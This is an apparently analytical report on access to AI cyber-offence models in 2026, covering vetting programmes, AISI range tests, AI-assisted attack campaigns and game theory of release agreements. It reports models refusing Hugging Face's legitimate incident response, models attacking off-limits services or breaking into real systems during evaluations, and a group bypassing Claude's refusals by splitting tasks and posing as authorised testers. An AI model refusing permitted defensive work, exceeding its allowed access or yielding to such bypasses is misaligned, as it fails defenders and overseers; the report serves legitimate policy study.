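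Some checks have taken effect later than announced. In August, OpenAI said that individual Daybreak users would need hardware keys from 1 September, but its help page lists 1 October as the deadline for existing users.

Attackers can also gain access through suppliers. According to one unconfirmed claim, unauthorised people reached Mythos Preview through a vendor. The route is plausible because a company that vets its customers carefully still relies on outside firms whose staff and computers may also have access.

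A larger programme gives attackers more organisations to target. Suppose that each organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, whether through a supplier, a stolen account or a dishonest employee. If these events are independent, a programme with 50 organisations has about a 40% chance of at least one leak in a year, and one with 200 has about an 87% chance. The 1% is invented, but even a small risk at each organisation can make a leak likely across a programme of moderate size.

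The damage from a breach depends on what the attacker gets. Commey points out that a company can monitor and withdraw access to a model that it hosts. If a criminal gets into an account, the company can close it once it notices, but nobody can recover the model's parameters after someone copies them. A programme with thousands of monitored accounts could therefore be safer than one with fifty members if the smaller one guards the parameters less well.

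Attackers can also try to get round the safeguards on public models without pretending to be defenders. Astra refuses 91.5% of disguised harmful requests. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts that look risky, so it may ban a persistent attacker before any request succeeds.

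OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) reports that the company gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the British and American government institutes to test its safeguards and capabilities. Commey, summarising other research, writes that users may be able to probe or bypass the safeguards on hosted models. Safeguards therefore slow attackers down but are a poor substitute for limiting who can use the most dangerous capabilities.

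Vetting users also does not stop a model from exceeding its instructions. One OpenAI test measures whether a model attacks off-limits services when its task is hard. Riley reports that, without the safety instructions OpenAI normally adds, GPT-5.6-Cyber did so in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With those instructions, GPT-6 Cyber never did so. For now, however, GPT-5.6-Cyber is more widely available, because every Red customer can use it while GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval.

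### When refusals stop defenders

Hugging Face ran into refusals while responding to the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. Its staff wanted AI to read the attack log, reconstruct what had happened, list the passwords and keys the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), safeguards on the commercial models the company tried first blocked its incident response work because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face did not name the models at first, but Fortune (2026) later reported that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused "a large part of that work".

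With GLM-5.2 running on its own computers instead, Hugging Face says, it finished in hours what would usually take days.

Hugging Face stressed that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. It advised other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to test it before they need it.

A vetted account would have helped Hugging Face only if it had applied for one before the attack, because a company can't wait for business checks and a suitability decision while an intruder is in its network. Hugging Face would also have had to send its log, which contained live credentials, to another company. Monitoring how people use a powerful model makes it safer to give strangers access, but also makes the model less attractive to defenders with secrets to protect.

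Hugging Face could at least choose another route, because it has AI engineers and the hardware to run a large model. Smaller companies often have neither, so a refusal may leave them with no AI help.

Approved customers also encounter refusals. OpenAI acknowledged in August that security researchers had met "persistent refusals" from GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model that only vetted customers could use. Some safeguards still apply in Daybreak Red, and OpenAI advises customers to contact support if they think a request was wrongly blocked.

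Some approved customers are refused because of setup mistakes. They can still get the public model's answers if an administrator has not switched Daybreak on, or if an automated request used a key from the wrong project. OpenAI tells new customers that a refusal may come from a setup mistake or a policy limit, and to check their settings first. Fixing the setup is a nuisance for a large bank, but it could take a two-person project longer than the security work.

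The question of how much friction to accept is related to the choice between publishing a model with safeguards and publishing it without them, for which Commey gives a formula. The safeguards are worth having if the casual misuse they deter outweighs the defensive work they obstruct, after allowing for the other benefits and losses of each release. Commey starts by assuming that safeguards deter 62% of casual misuse and make the model 13% less useful to defenders. If a unit of defensive ability prevents one unit of harm, safeguards are worth having under the formula until they make the model about 25% less useful to defenders.

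All of these numbers are illustrative, and a hosted model differs from a published one. In the formula, the burden on defenders is an average over all their work. For Hugging Face's log, the burden from Opus and Fable was far above 25%. That justifies an exception for people who respond to attacks, but it would not justify removing the safeguards for everyone if they rarely obstruct other defenders.

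### A small circle or many vetted defenders?

Anthropic argues for limiting access to a small group because it expects others to catch up soon. "Cheap, fast AI models with powerful cyber capabilities are around the corner," it wrote in June, and it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Fortune (2026) quotes its earlier warning that such skills would spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". If there is little time, it makes sense to begin with the code most people depend on.

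OpenAI also believes that time is short. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, calls the present a "defender's window" before advanced attack skills become widely available. But OpenAI draws a different conclusion about access. In April it wanted a system that would "avoid arbitrarily deciding who gets access for legitimate use and who doesn't" and serve small defenders as well as large ones.

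The companies therefore disagree mainly about how far defensive work by some organisations protects everyone else. A small group with access can do most of that work if fixes to Firefox, Windows and Linux protect nearly everyone, but the group has to be large if defenders everywhere have their own weak points.

Glasswing's results partly support Anthropic. According to 정, the programme found more than 129,000 flaws between April and July, including 33,000 that Anthropic considered high-risk. Mosk's data suggest that the members' extra disclosures did not help attackers. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people outside the programme.

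Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Part of the reason is the backlog of unrepaired flaws. The backlog also weakens OpenAI's argument, since thousands more people searching the same code would mostly add to it.

Broad access helps more with work that defenders have to do themselves. For example, Hugging Face had to read its own log, and the council has a customised version of Postbox that no vendor will check. Commey finds that giving access to a selected group can replace broad access only if that group covers and protects about as much as the wider population of defenders would. Fifty large American organisations did not come close to that, although they may have been the right ones to start with.

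The argument for limiting access to a small group also gets weaker once capable attackers have a substitute. In Commey's analysis, the remaining benefits are keeping the model from casual criminals and avoiding irreversible losses.

By that test, Anthropic widened access a little late. It opened all three tiers to applications on 6 October, about five weeks after GLM-5.3's weights probably became available. In that time, a criminal with enough hardware could have run a model that writes complete exploits, while most defenders could not yet apply for a similar one from Anthropic. The Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access will have helped some defenders.

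GPT-6 Cyber is now well ahead of any open-weight model, so the case for releasing it to a small group first is strong again. That case would be even stronger if OpenAI widened access only when comparable models became available, instead of promising the model to Red customers "over the coming weeks".

### Does a second programme add defenders?

In April, OpenAI named the 17 organisations on its first customer list, and at least six of them already had Mythos Preview through Glasswing. Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks were among Glasswing's eleven launch partners, and Cloudflare was also a member. The overlap could be larger, because Glasswing had more than 40 other members.

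Seven of the remaining eleven are banks or investment firms. iVerify and SpecterOps are specialist security companies that a list of the world's most important software would probably miss. OpenAI also gave grants to four security companies, including Trail of Bits, which later ran Patch the Planet with OpenAI.

O'Shei names Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks as users of GPT-6 Cyber in November, and all three had used Mythos Preview months earlier.

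OpenAI's programme adds more people at its lower levels. IDM saw it as the more realistic route for security professionals in Australia and New Zealand, because they could apply without an invitation. Independent researchers can join Daybreak Blue, and open-source maintainers have signed up for Patch the Planet. But Blue mostly reduces refusals on general models, so these new defenders gain much less capability than the banks do. A follower release open only to a few approved organisations will mostly reach companies that the first release already reached.

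Serving the same company twice can still be useful. After Mythos Preview had found 271 flaws in Firefox, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 more that Mozilla rated high severity. Mozilla has fixed many of the 81. Some may be in code that Mozilla wrote after the first search, and a newer Anthropic model might have found them too.

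## Have attackers gained so far?

Attackers have gained speed and scale from AI in 2026, but the recorded attacks seem to have relied little on the models that Anthropic and OpenAI restricted. In tests, the best models can now break into a well-secured company network without help. Real attackers have mostly combined cheap models with free hacking software and targeted old weaknesses.

### Simulated break-ins

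The UK's AISI tests models on ranges, simulated company networks that a model tries to take over. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps of one range, The Last Ones. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes computers that control physical equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack those computers.

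AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber agency, reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the models to find, but AISI planted none in Zero Energy.

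The table includes the May results that Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

| Range | Model | Results published | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
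| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two and a half months later, and its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed guesses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for a lot longer.

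A real attack would have been harder. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not simply repeat the test. Nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models extra access at the start, so it is less certain that they could have found the whole route from outside. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score excludes the runs it did not complete.

Model fees would probably not stop an attacker even if defenders were present. If defenders blocked nine runs in ten, each success would cost about $1,680 in fees, which is very little for control of a company's network. The bigger problem for the attacker is that every failed run could alert the target. The tests did not measure this risk, and the April tests did not penalize models for actions that would have set off alarms.

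A second evaluator, Irregular, also found that Astra was more skilled than Sol, but by a smaller margin. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which includes attacks on real software and hardware, Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, while Sol solved 14% and 17%. Neither solved any in the top category, Elite. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels may not match what is difficult for a model.

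The British government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (DSIT and NCSC, 2026) warned in June that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real use. The government had staff scan its own public code with frontier models in weekly sessions to see what they would find.

According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems by accident during security evaluations over the summer. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is the best known. In most cases, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. Even a model that can write a new browser exploit may not need one if the target has left a key exposed.

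### What attackers have done

Anthropic reported the first large case in November 2025. A group that it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and people made a handful of important decisions. The group bypassed Claude's refusals by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to be a security company doing authorised tests. Claude sometimes invented passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its output.

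Claude Code was sold to the public, and the campaign took place months before Glasswing, so neither a restricted model nor a follower release could have contributed to it.

Most of the cases since August 2026 involve ARTEX, a free program that its developer put online in July as a tool for authorised security testing. The user describes a goal in ordinary words, and the program divides the work among several AI agents, which look for ways into the target system, try them and copy data out. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user connects Claude, GPT or a Chinese model such as DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi.

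The FBI described the attacks in an alert on 13 November, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours. Financially motivated attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another attack, intruders used a compromise affecting customers of ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers, to try to sign in at more than 2,250 other organisations. *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) identifies these attackers as Storm-0940, a group linked to China, and reports that they gained privileged access to some of the hundreds of organisations they targeted.

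The best-documented spying campaign came in October. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a China-linked group that connected ARTEX to DeepSeek and another commercial model. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports more than 200 targets, with activity after a break-in confirmed at nine, or about 4%. The real share could be higher, since a security company cannot see inside every victim's network.

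Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) adds that the group got deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and compromised an interior ministry in the Middle East. It says no government or victim had confirmed the findings. But CrowdStrike had unusually direct evidence, because it recovered the agents' transcripts from the server that ran the attack, which was sometimes left open to the internet.

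Amazon found attackers stealing the keys that programs use to log in to paid AI services. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, quotes Amazon's description of a "self-sustaining operation", in which attackers used stolen keys to run the AI that searched for more keys. A stolen key gives access to whatever its owner can use, so the key of a customer vetted for restricted models is worth more to a criminal than an ordinary one. OpenAI's rule that GPT-6 Cyber accepts automated requests only from registered networks is a sensible defence against the use of stolen keys.

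### Which models did they use?

The FBI analyzed attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX and found mostly Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. Attackers chose Flash because it was cheap and capable enough, and it did not noticeably resist requests presented as security testing.

A follower's release can help attackers only if they use the released model or something derived from it. DeepSeek is not part of the exchange of releases between Anthropic and OpenAI, and its Flash models are cheap general models. Even the larger DeepSeek V4-Pro did no better than Opus 4.5 in AISI's tests. Neither Mythos Preview nor the models OpenAI released in response would explain what an attacker did with Flash.

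The new part was the harness. Fort's experiments had shown that a good harness can make a cheap model much better at finding flaws, and ARTEX seems to have done something similar for break-ins. Companies that restrict their models don't control the harnesses. The developer took ARTEX offline on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies, modified versions and a paid edition stayed available.

Counts of ARTEX consoles, the pages its users control it from, give a rough idea of how far it has spread. Lake's *ARTEX* (2026) found 1,465 computers with consoles open to the internet in early November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 between June and late November, 90% of which first appeared after the developer had withdrawn the program. The second count is a total for almost six months, so comparing the two doesn't show how much use grew. Some consoles belong to researchers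 and security testers, and the counts will miss many that attackers have hidden.

That last group limits what anyone can conclude about models. The FBI and CrowdStrike learned most about attackers who were careless or noisy. A spy agency that used GLM-5.3 or a stolen Claude account to write exploits would try to keep its console off the open internet. CrowdStrike's case also includes a second commercial model that its summary does not name. There is therefore good evidence that ordinary attackers did not need a restricted model, but much weaker evidence that no skilled attacker had one.

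This seems to strengthen Saxe's complaint that defenders were locked out of Mythos while attackers had open-weight models. The restrictions did not stop the attackers who used ARTEX, because what they needed was already available. But the restrictions may have prevented something worse, such as the same groups turning each month's patches into working exploits.

### Did attacks increase after the releases?

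The answer depends on the measure. Counts by Garrity and Rapid7 showed no surge in exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, when Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4-Cyber and both versions of GPT-5.5-Cyber were released. In late September, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that officials still saw no matching rise in exploitation.

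Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, but did not put a number on it. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had been hit. The NCSC blamed free hacking frameworks, of which ARTEX was the most prominent, combined with cheap open models or access to other models bought from illegal resellers.

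The two statements can both be true, because counts of exploited flaws cover only entries in the public catalogue. The frameworks are good at finding weaknesses that never get an entry, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected login page on one company's website. The FBI names supplier portals, old services and staff applications as typical ways in. The NCSC wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". A campaign that broke into a hundred councils through leaked passwords would not raise VulnCheck's or Rapid7's count.

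Murphy and Stone expected AI to bring more attacks on neglected organisations such as the council. An agent that costs a few dollars can check all of the council's old systems overnight.

Part of the rise may come from how attacks are labelled. ARTEX leaves many traces, so investigators who know them can recognise an attack that they would earlier have attributed to an ordinary criminal. By October, ARTEX was famous and people were looking for it. It is also easy to blame ARTEX for incidents without evidence. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, notes that the FBI's November alert coincided with outages at Microsoft 365, several large US banks and the aviation authority, but that no evidence linked ARTEX to any of them.

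The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reached a similar conclusion before any of these releases. It found that AI was making attacks faster and larger, but that its effect on how often they happen was unknown. The NCSC's statement of a "marked rise" is the first official one since then to indicate more attacks, but it gives no figures and covers only AI-assisted attacks.

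### What would show an effect?

Even a real effect would be hard to see in the published counts. Garrity found that about 200 flaws were exploited within a month of publication in each recent half-year. If exploits occurred independently, two such counts would often differ by 20 or 30 through chance alone, and the count would have to rise from 200 to about 240 for the change to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Rapid7's quarterly count would have to rise from 45 to about 66. The true thresholds are higher because attackers often exploit several flaws in one campaign, which makes the counts vary more.

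Timing makes it even harder to attribute a change in exploitation to any one release. VulnCheck's median delay before evidence of exploitation appears is 80 days, while the releases came about a month apart. Any effect of GPT-5.6-Cyber, available from 10 August, would still have been emerging when GPT-6 Astra, the larger Anthropic programme and GPT-6 Cyber arrived. GLM-5.3's weights and ARTEX also came out in the same months. Nobody could separate these effects using a single line on a chart, and the count for the second half of the year is still incomplete.

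Looking at the kind of attack would be more informative than counting attacks. Each possible cause should leave a different pattern:

| Possible cause | Where a rise should appear | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers get a model that writes exploits well | Newly patched flaws in browsers and operating systems, including those rated hard to exploit | No clear rise in exploited flaws |
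| Cheap models with a good harness | Leaked keys, weak logins and neglected systems | "Marked rise" since September, according to the NCSC |
| Investigators recognise AI more often | More attacks labelled as AI-assisted, with the total unchanged | Impossible to rule out without totals |

The second row fits best so far. If a follower's model had given attackers the capability that Anthropic withheld in April, the first sign should be a cluster of working attacks on newly patched flaws, within hours or days of the patches' release. Xiao and colleagues showed that Mythos Preview could build such attacks in a laboratory, and Lee did something similar with GLM-5.3. The public counts don't show criminals doing this on a large scale.

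Investigators and AI companies could provide better data by publishing the model, its version and its access tier for each attack. Investigators sometimes recover an attacker's transcripts, as CrowdStrike did, and AI companies can search their own logs for the same attack. With these details, outsiders could see whether a newly released model appeared in attacks and how soon. It would also help to know whether the attacker had managed the same thing before with an older model. Without that, a switch to the newest model could be mistaken for a gain in ability.

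Failed attempts matter too, but victims mostly report successful attacks. Security companies run honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract attackers. An unchanging set of honeypots would record daily attempts, including those that failed. Researchers could then compare attempts that need an advanced exploit with attempts that use a stolen password, before and after a release. Mosk made this kind of comparison between Glasswing's members and outsiders, but an equivalent study of attackers is harder because researchers have no such list of them.

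### Detection and response

Defenders have better figures for fixing flaws than for catching intruders. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that big suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. The clearest figure on response time is still Hugging Face's estimate of hours instead of days, which is one company's account of one incident.

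The frameworks are noisy, which gives defenders a chance to respond. The NCSC considers them easy to detect, though it warns that later ones may be built for stealth. The FBI is less optimistic, because an attack that reaches its goal in under three hours leaves little time to act on an alert. At Postbox's clinic, the alert would probably sit unread in a log until the contractor's next visit.

Horne's colleague Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. An attacker loses little when an agent makes a mistake, but a defender's agent that shuts down suspicious computers could shut down a hospital's booking system by mistake. People therefore keep control of those decisions, which slows the response. For this reason, Chismon expected attacks to grow in the short term while automated defences catch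 up.

Attacks still need people. In a notice on 5 December, the FBI said that people choose the targets and supervise the attacks, while the tools add speed and scale, but it gave no count of incidents. Ordinary good practice, such as removing old keys and closing unused services, could have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. A clinic or a council can do that without access to a restricted model, though the work takes staff time.

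## Could AI companies agree on how to release security models?

Anthropic and OpenAI each decide for themselves who gets their security models and when. If they followed a common rule, defenders would know how long they had to prepare. But a company could earn more by breaking the rule while its rival kept to it.

### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies, A and B, both have a new model that writes exploits well. Each can hold a defender-first window, in which only vetted defenders may use the model, or break it by selling the model to everyone at once. If both hold, each gets a payoff of 3. A company that breaks alone gets 4, because it picks up customers who don't want to wait, and it leaves its rival with 1. If both break, suppose each gets 2, since neither wins customers from the other and attackers get the models early. All the numbers are invented. A's payoff comes first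 in each cell:

| | B holds | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A breaks | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gets more by breaking the agreement, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps the agreement, and 2 instead of 1 if B breaks it. The same is true for B, so both break the agreement and get 2, although both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, describes a similar problem with automated AI research, in which each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

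Breaking the agreement pays partly because other people suffer most of the harm. Commey writes a company's objective as its profit minus χ times the harm a release causes, where χ is the share of the harm the company bears. Suppose breaking the agreement alone brings in 1.5 units of extra profit and causes 10 units of harm. If χ is 0.05, the company bears 0.5 units of harm, so its objective rises by 1, from 3 to 4. If χ is above 0.15, breaking the agreement leaves the company worse off. A law that made companies pay for attacks carried out with their models would raise χ.

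A fixed penalty works too. A fine of 1.5 lowers the lone breaker's payoff from 4 to 2.5, so neither company gains by breaking while the other holds. If every breaker pays the fine, holding is best whatever the rival does. But the penalty may fall only on a lone breaker, as with bad publicity that fades once both companies break. Two companies that both break then still get 2 each, and neither gains by going back to holding alone, so each will hold only if it trusts the other to hold. The penalty also has to be larger if some breaches go unnoticed. If a regulator catches half of them, the fine must be above 2.

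Restraint is easier because the companies face the same choice with every new generation of models. Suppose each of two companies holds back until the other stops doing so, and never holds back again after that. The first to stop gains 1 extra point once, then gets 2 points instead of 3 in every later round. Holding back is the better choice for a company that values the next round at least half as much as the current one. If a breach takes two rounds to notice, the company must value the next round at least 71% as much. Everyone can see a public release on the day it happens, but a company could loosen its refusals or its customer checks for months before anyone noticed.

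An agreement becomes more fragile as more companies join. If each company has an independent 90% chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them do is 81% with two companies and 53% with six.

An open-weight release by an outsider can remove the reason to hold. The difference between 3 and 2 in the table is the value of a successful window to each company, and it disappears once attackers can download a comparable model. Two companies that hold then do no better than two that break. A fine could still force them to wait, but waiting would mostly keep the model from defenders who had not passed the checks. GLM-5.3 brought Mythos Preview close to that situation within about five months.

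The game is too pessimistic about whether companies will restrain themselves, because Anthropic held back Mythos Preview and OpenAI delayed Astra without any agreement. The payoff for being the only company to break an agreement may therefore be less than 4, perhaps because customers and governments would blame that company for the attacks that followed.

Most follower releases went only to vetted users, so they would not have broken a window either. GPT-5.5 is a harder case because it was a general model on public sale that came close to Mythos Preview in some tests. A rule that covered only products with "Cyber" in the name would have missed it, so a rule would have to apply to any model above a measured level of skill and define which safeguards are good enough for a public release.

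### Clauses about rivals in the companies' policies

In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which introduced the April 2025 version of its safety policy, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

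Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. In the game, though, a threat to respond in kind can support restraint, because a rival gains less by breaking first if it expects OpenAI to follow. The threat only works on a rival that cares what OpenAI does. A Chinese developer of open-weight models was never going to share a window with OpenAI, so it would lose nothing if OpenAI followed.

GLM-5.3 would probably have met the clause's trigger, since simple techniques got past its safeguards in most of Anthropic's tests. The third condition would still make it hard for OpenAI to loosen the terms for GPT-6 Cyber, because that model is well ahead of any open-weight one and giving it to more people would add risk that GLM-5.3 had not already created. The clause may also change. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach. By August, according to Axios'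 *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was rewriting the framework because its models were reaching the critical thresholds.

Anthropic changed its policy six weeks before it announced Mythos Preview. It had previously promised to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, the company reasons that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because Anthropic might otherwise fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety.

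The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix lists commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay a model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
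- If all the relevant competitors can make such an argument for their own models, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and will delay if it has to.
- If one competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything.

The first commitment therefore weakens when a rival catches up. It would not have covered Mythos Preview anyway, because both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could replace its own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. A model could write exploits for every browser on the market without meeting that definition. Anthropic also admits that it often won't know enough about competitors to tell which case applies, which is the same problem as hidden breaches in the game. In April,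 Anthropic clarified in its policy that it may pause in other circumstances too.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards or must stay unreleased. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators.

Landolt and colleagues point out that all three frameworks cover whether a company may deploy a model but not how long defenders should have it first. A company could follow its own policy and still give defenders no head start.

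### Why disclosing a flaw is easier

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the obvious precedent, because it gives defenders a limited period of secrecy. In the standard model by Arora and colleagues, as Landolt and colleagues summarise it, a coordinator decides how long to keep a reported flaw secret, and the software maker decides when to release a fix. The best policy for society in this model is a deadline long enough for the maker to write the patch but short enough to make it hurry.

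Postbox shows why both extremes are worse. Suppose its volunteers need at least 30 days to write a fix, but always take as long as the deadline allows, and would take 200 days with no deadline. Each day there is some chance that a criminal finds the flaw independently. The table gives the average number of days a criminal knows of the flaw before a fix exists. The inputs are invented, not taken from Arora's work.

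| Deadline | 0.1% chance of discovery a day | 1% chance of discovery a day |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 30 | 30 |
| 30 days | 0.4 | 4 |
| 90 days | 4 | 31 |
| None | 19 | 114 |

A 30-day deadline is best here only because the volunteers need exactly that long. A company that needed 80 days would miss it and leave its users exposed for 50 days. A single deadline has to suit slow makers as well as quick ones, which is one argument for the industry's usual 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension. If AI tools make criminals ten times as likely to find the flaw, as in the right-hand column, 90 days of secrecy protects users no better than publishing at once.

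Researchers disagree about how well disclosure works. Landolt and colleagues cite Rescorla, who found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws substantially improves software. They also cite Canann, who concluded that disclosure helps only if enough users install the fixes and zero-days are so cheap that criminals would attack anyway. The 90-day practice is widely accepted, but the evidence that such windows work is weaker than its popularity suggests.

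Coordinated disclosure survives as a custom because it requires little of anyone. The researcher who found the flaw in Postbox deals with one set of maintainers. If they ignore her, she can enforce the deadline by publishing, and she needs no one's permission to do so. She loses no sales while she waits, and everyone can see when the fix comes out.

A window for models has none of these advantages. Several companies have comparable models, and each loses sales by waiting. If OpenAI released a dangerous model early, Anthropic could hardly retaliate by publishing its own, because that would give attackers a second one. No single event marks the end of the danger, since the flaws are spread over thousands of projects. Commey compares a substitute model to a criminal who finds the flaw independently, and deployment by the selected defenders to the patch. The comparison is right about timing,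 but it leaves out rival companies, which are the main obstacle to an agreement.

### What governments and companies have tried

In June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary framework under which companies give the US government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly does not require a license, but an October analysis in Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system because the government also had export controls and used them.

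The government's action affected Anthropic more than OpenAI. Anthropic's two models were off the market in June, while OpenAI was free to release the full GPT-5.5-Cyber, though it gave that model to only a few partners.

By the end of the month the government was restricting both companies' releases. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to around 20 approved organisations at the government's request. On the day OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. This was the closest the companies came to a common release window in 2026, and neither had proposed it. OpenAI called the limit temporary and said it did not want government-controlled access to become the norm, but it was working with the White House on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

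On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering whether to give the accord legal force. The accord might be useful groundwork for a rule on releases, because audits could help show whether a company had followed the rule.

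Earlier that month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Outside evaluators would first work inside each company with access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and finally governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone.

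*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with an outline for legislation. Two of its five elements matter most for release rules. One would let the government block dangerous releases, under a defined process that would prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The other would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its next ones.

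Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the initial training on a large body of text. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

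The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the delay to achieve little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days in the group's model, though he thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic loses far less than six weeks of progress because its other research continues in the meantime.

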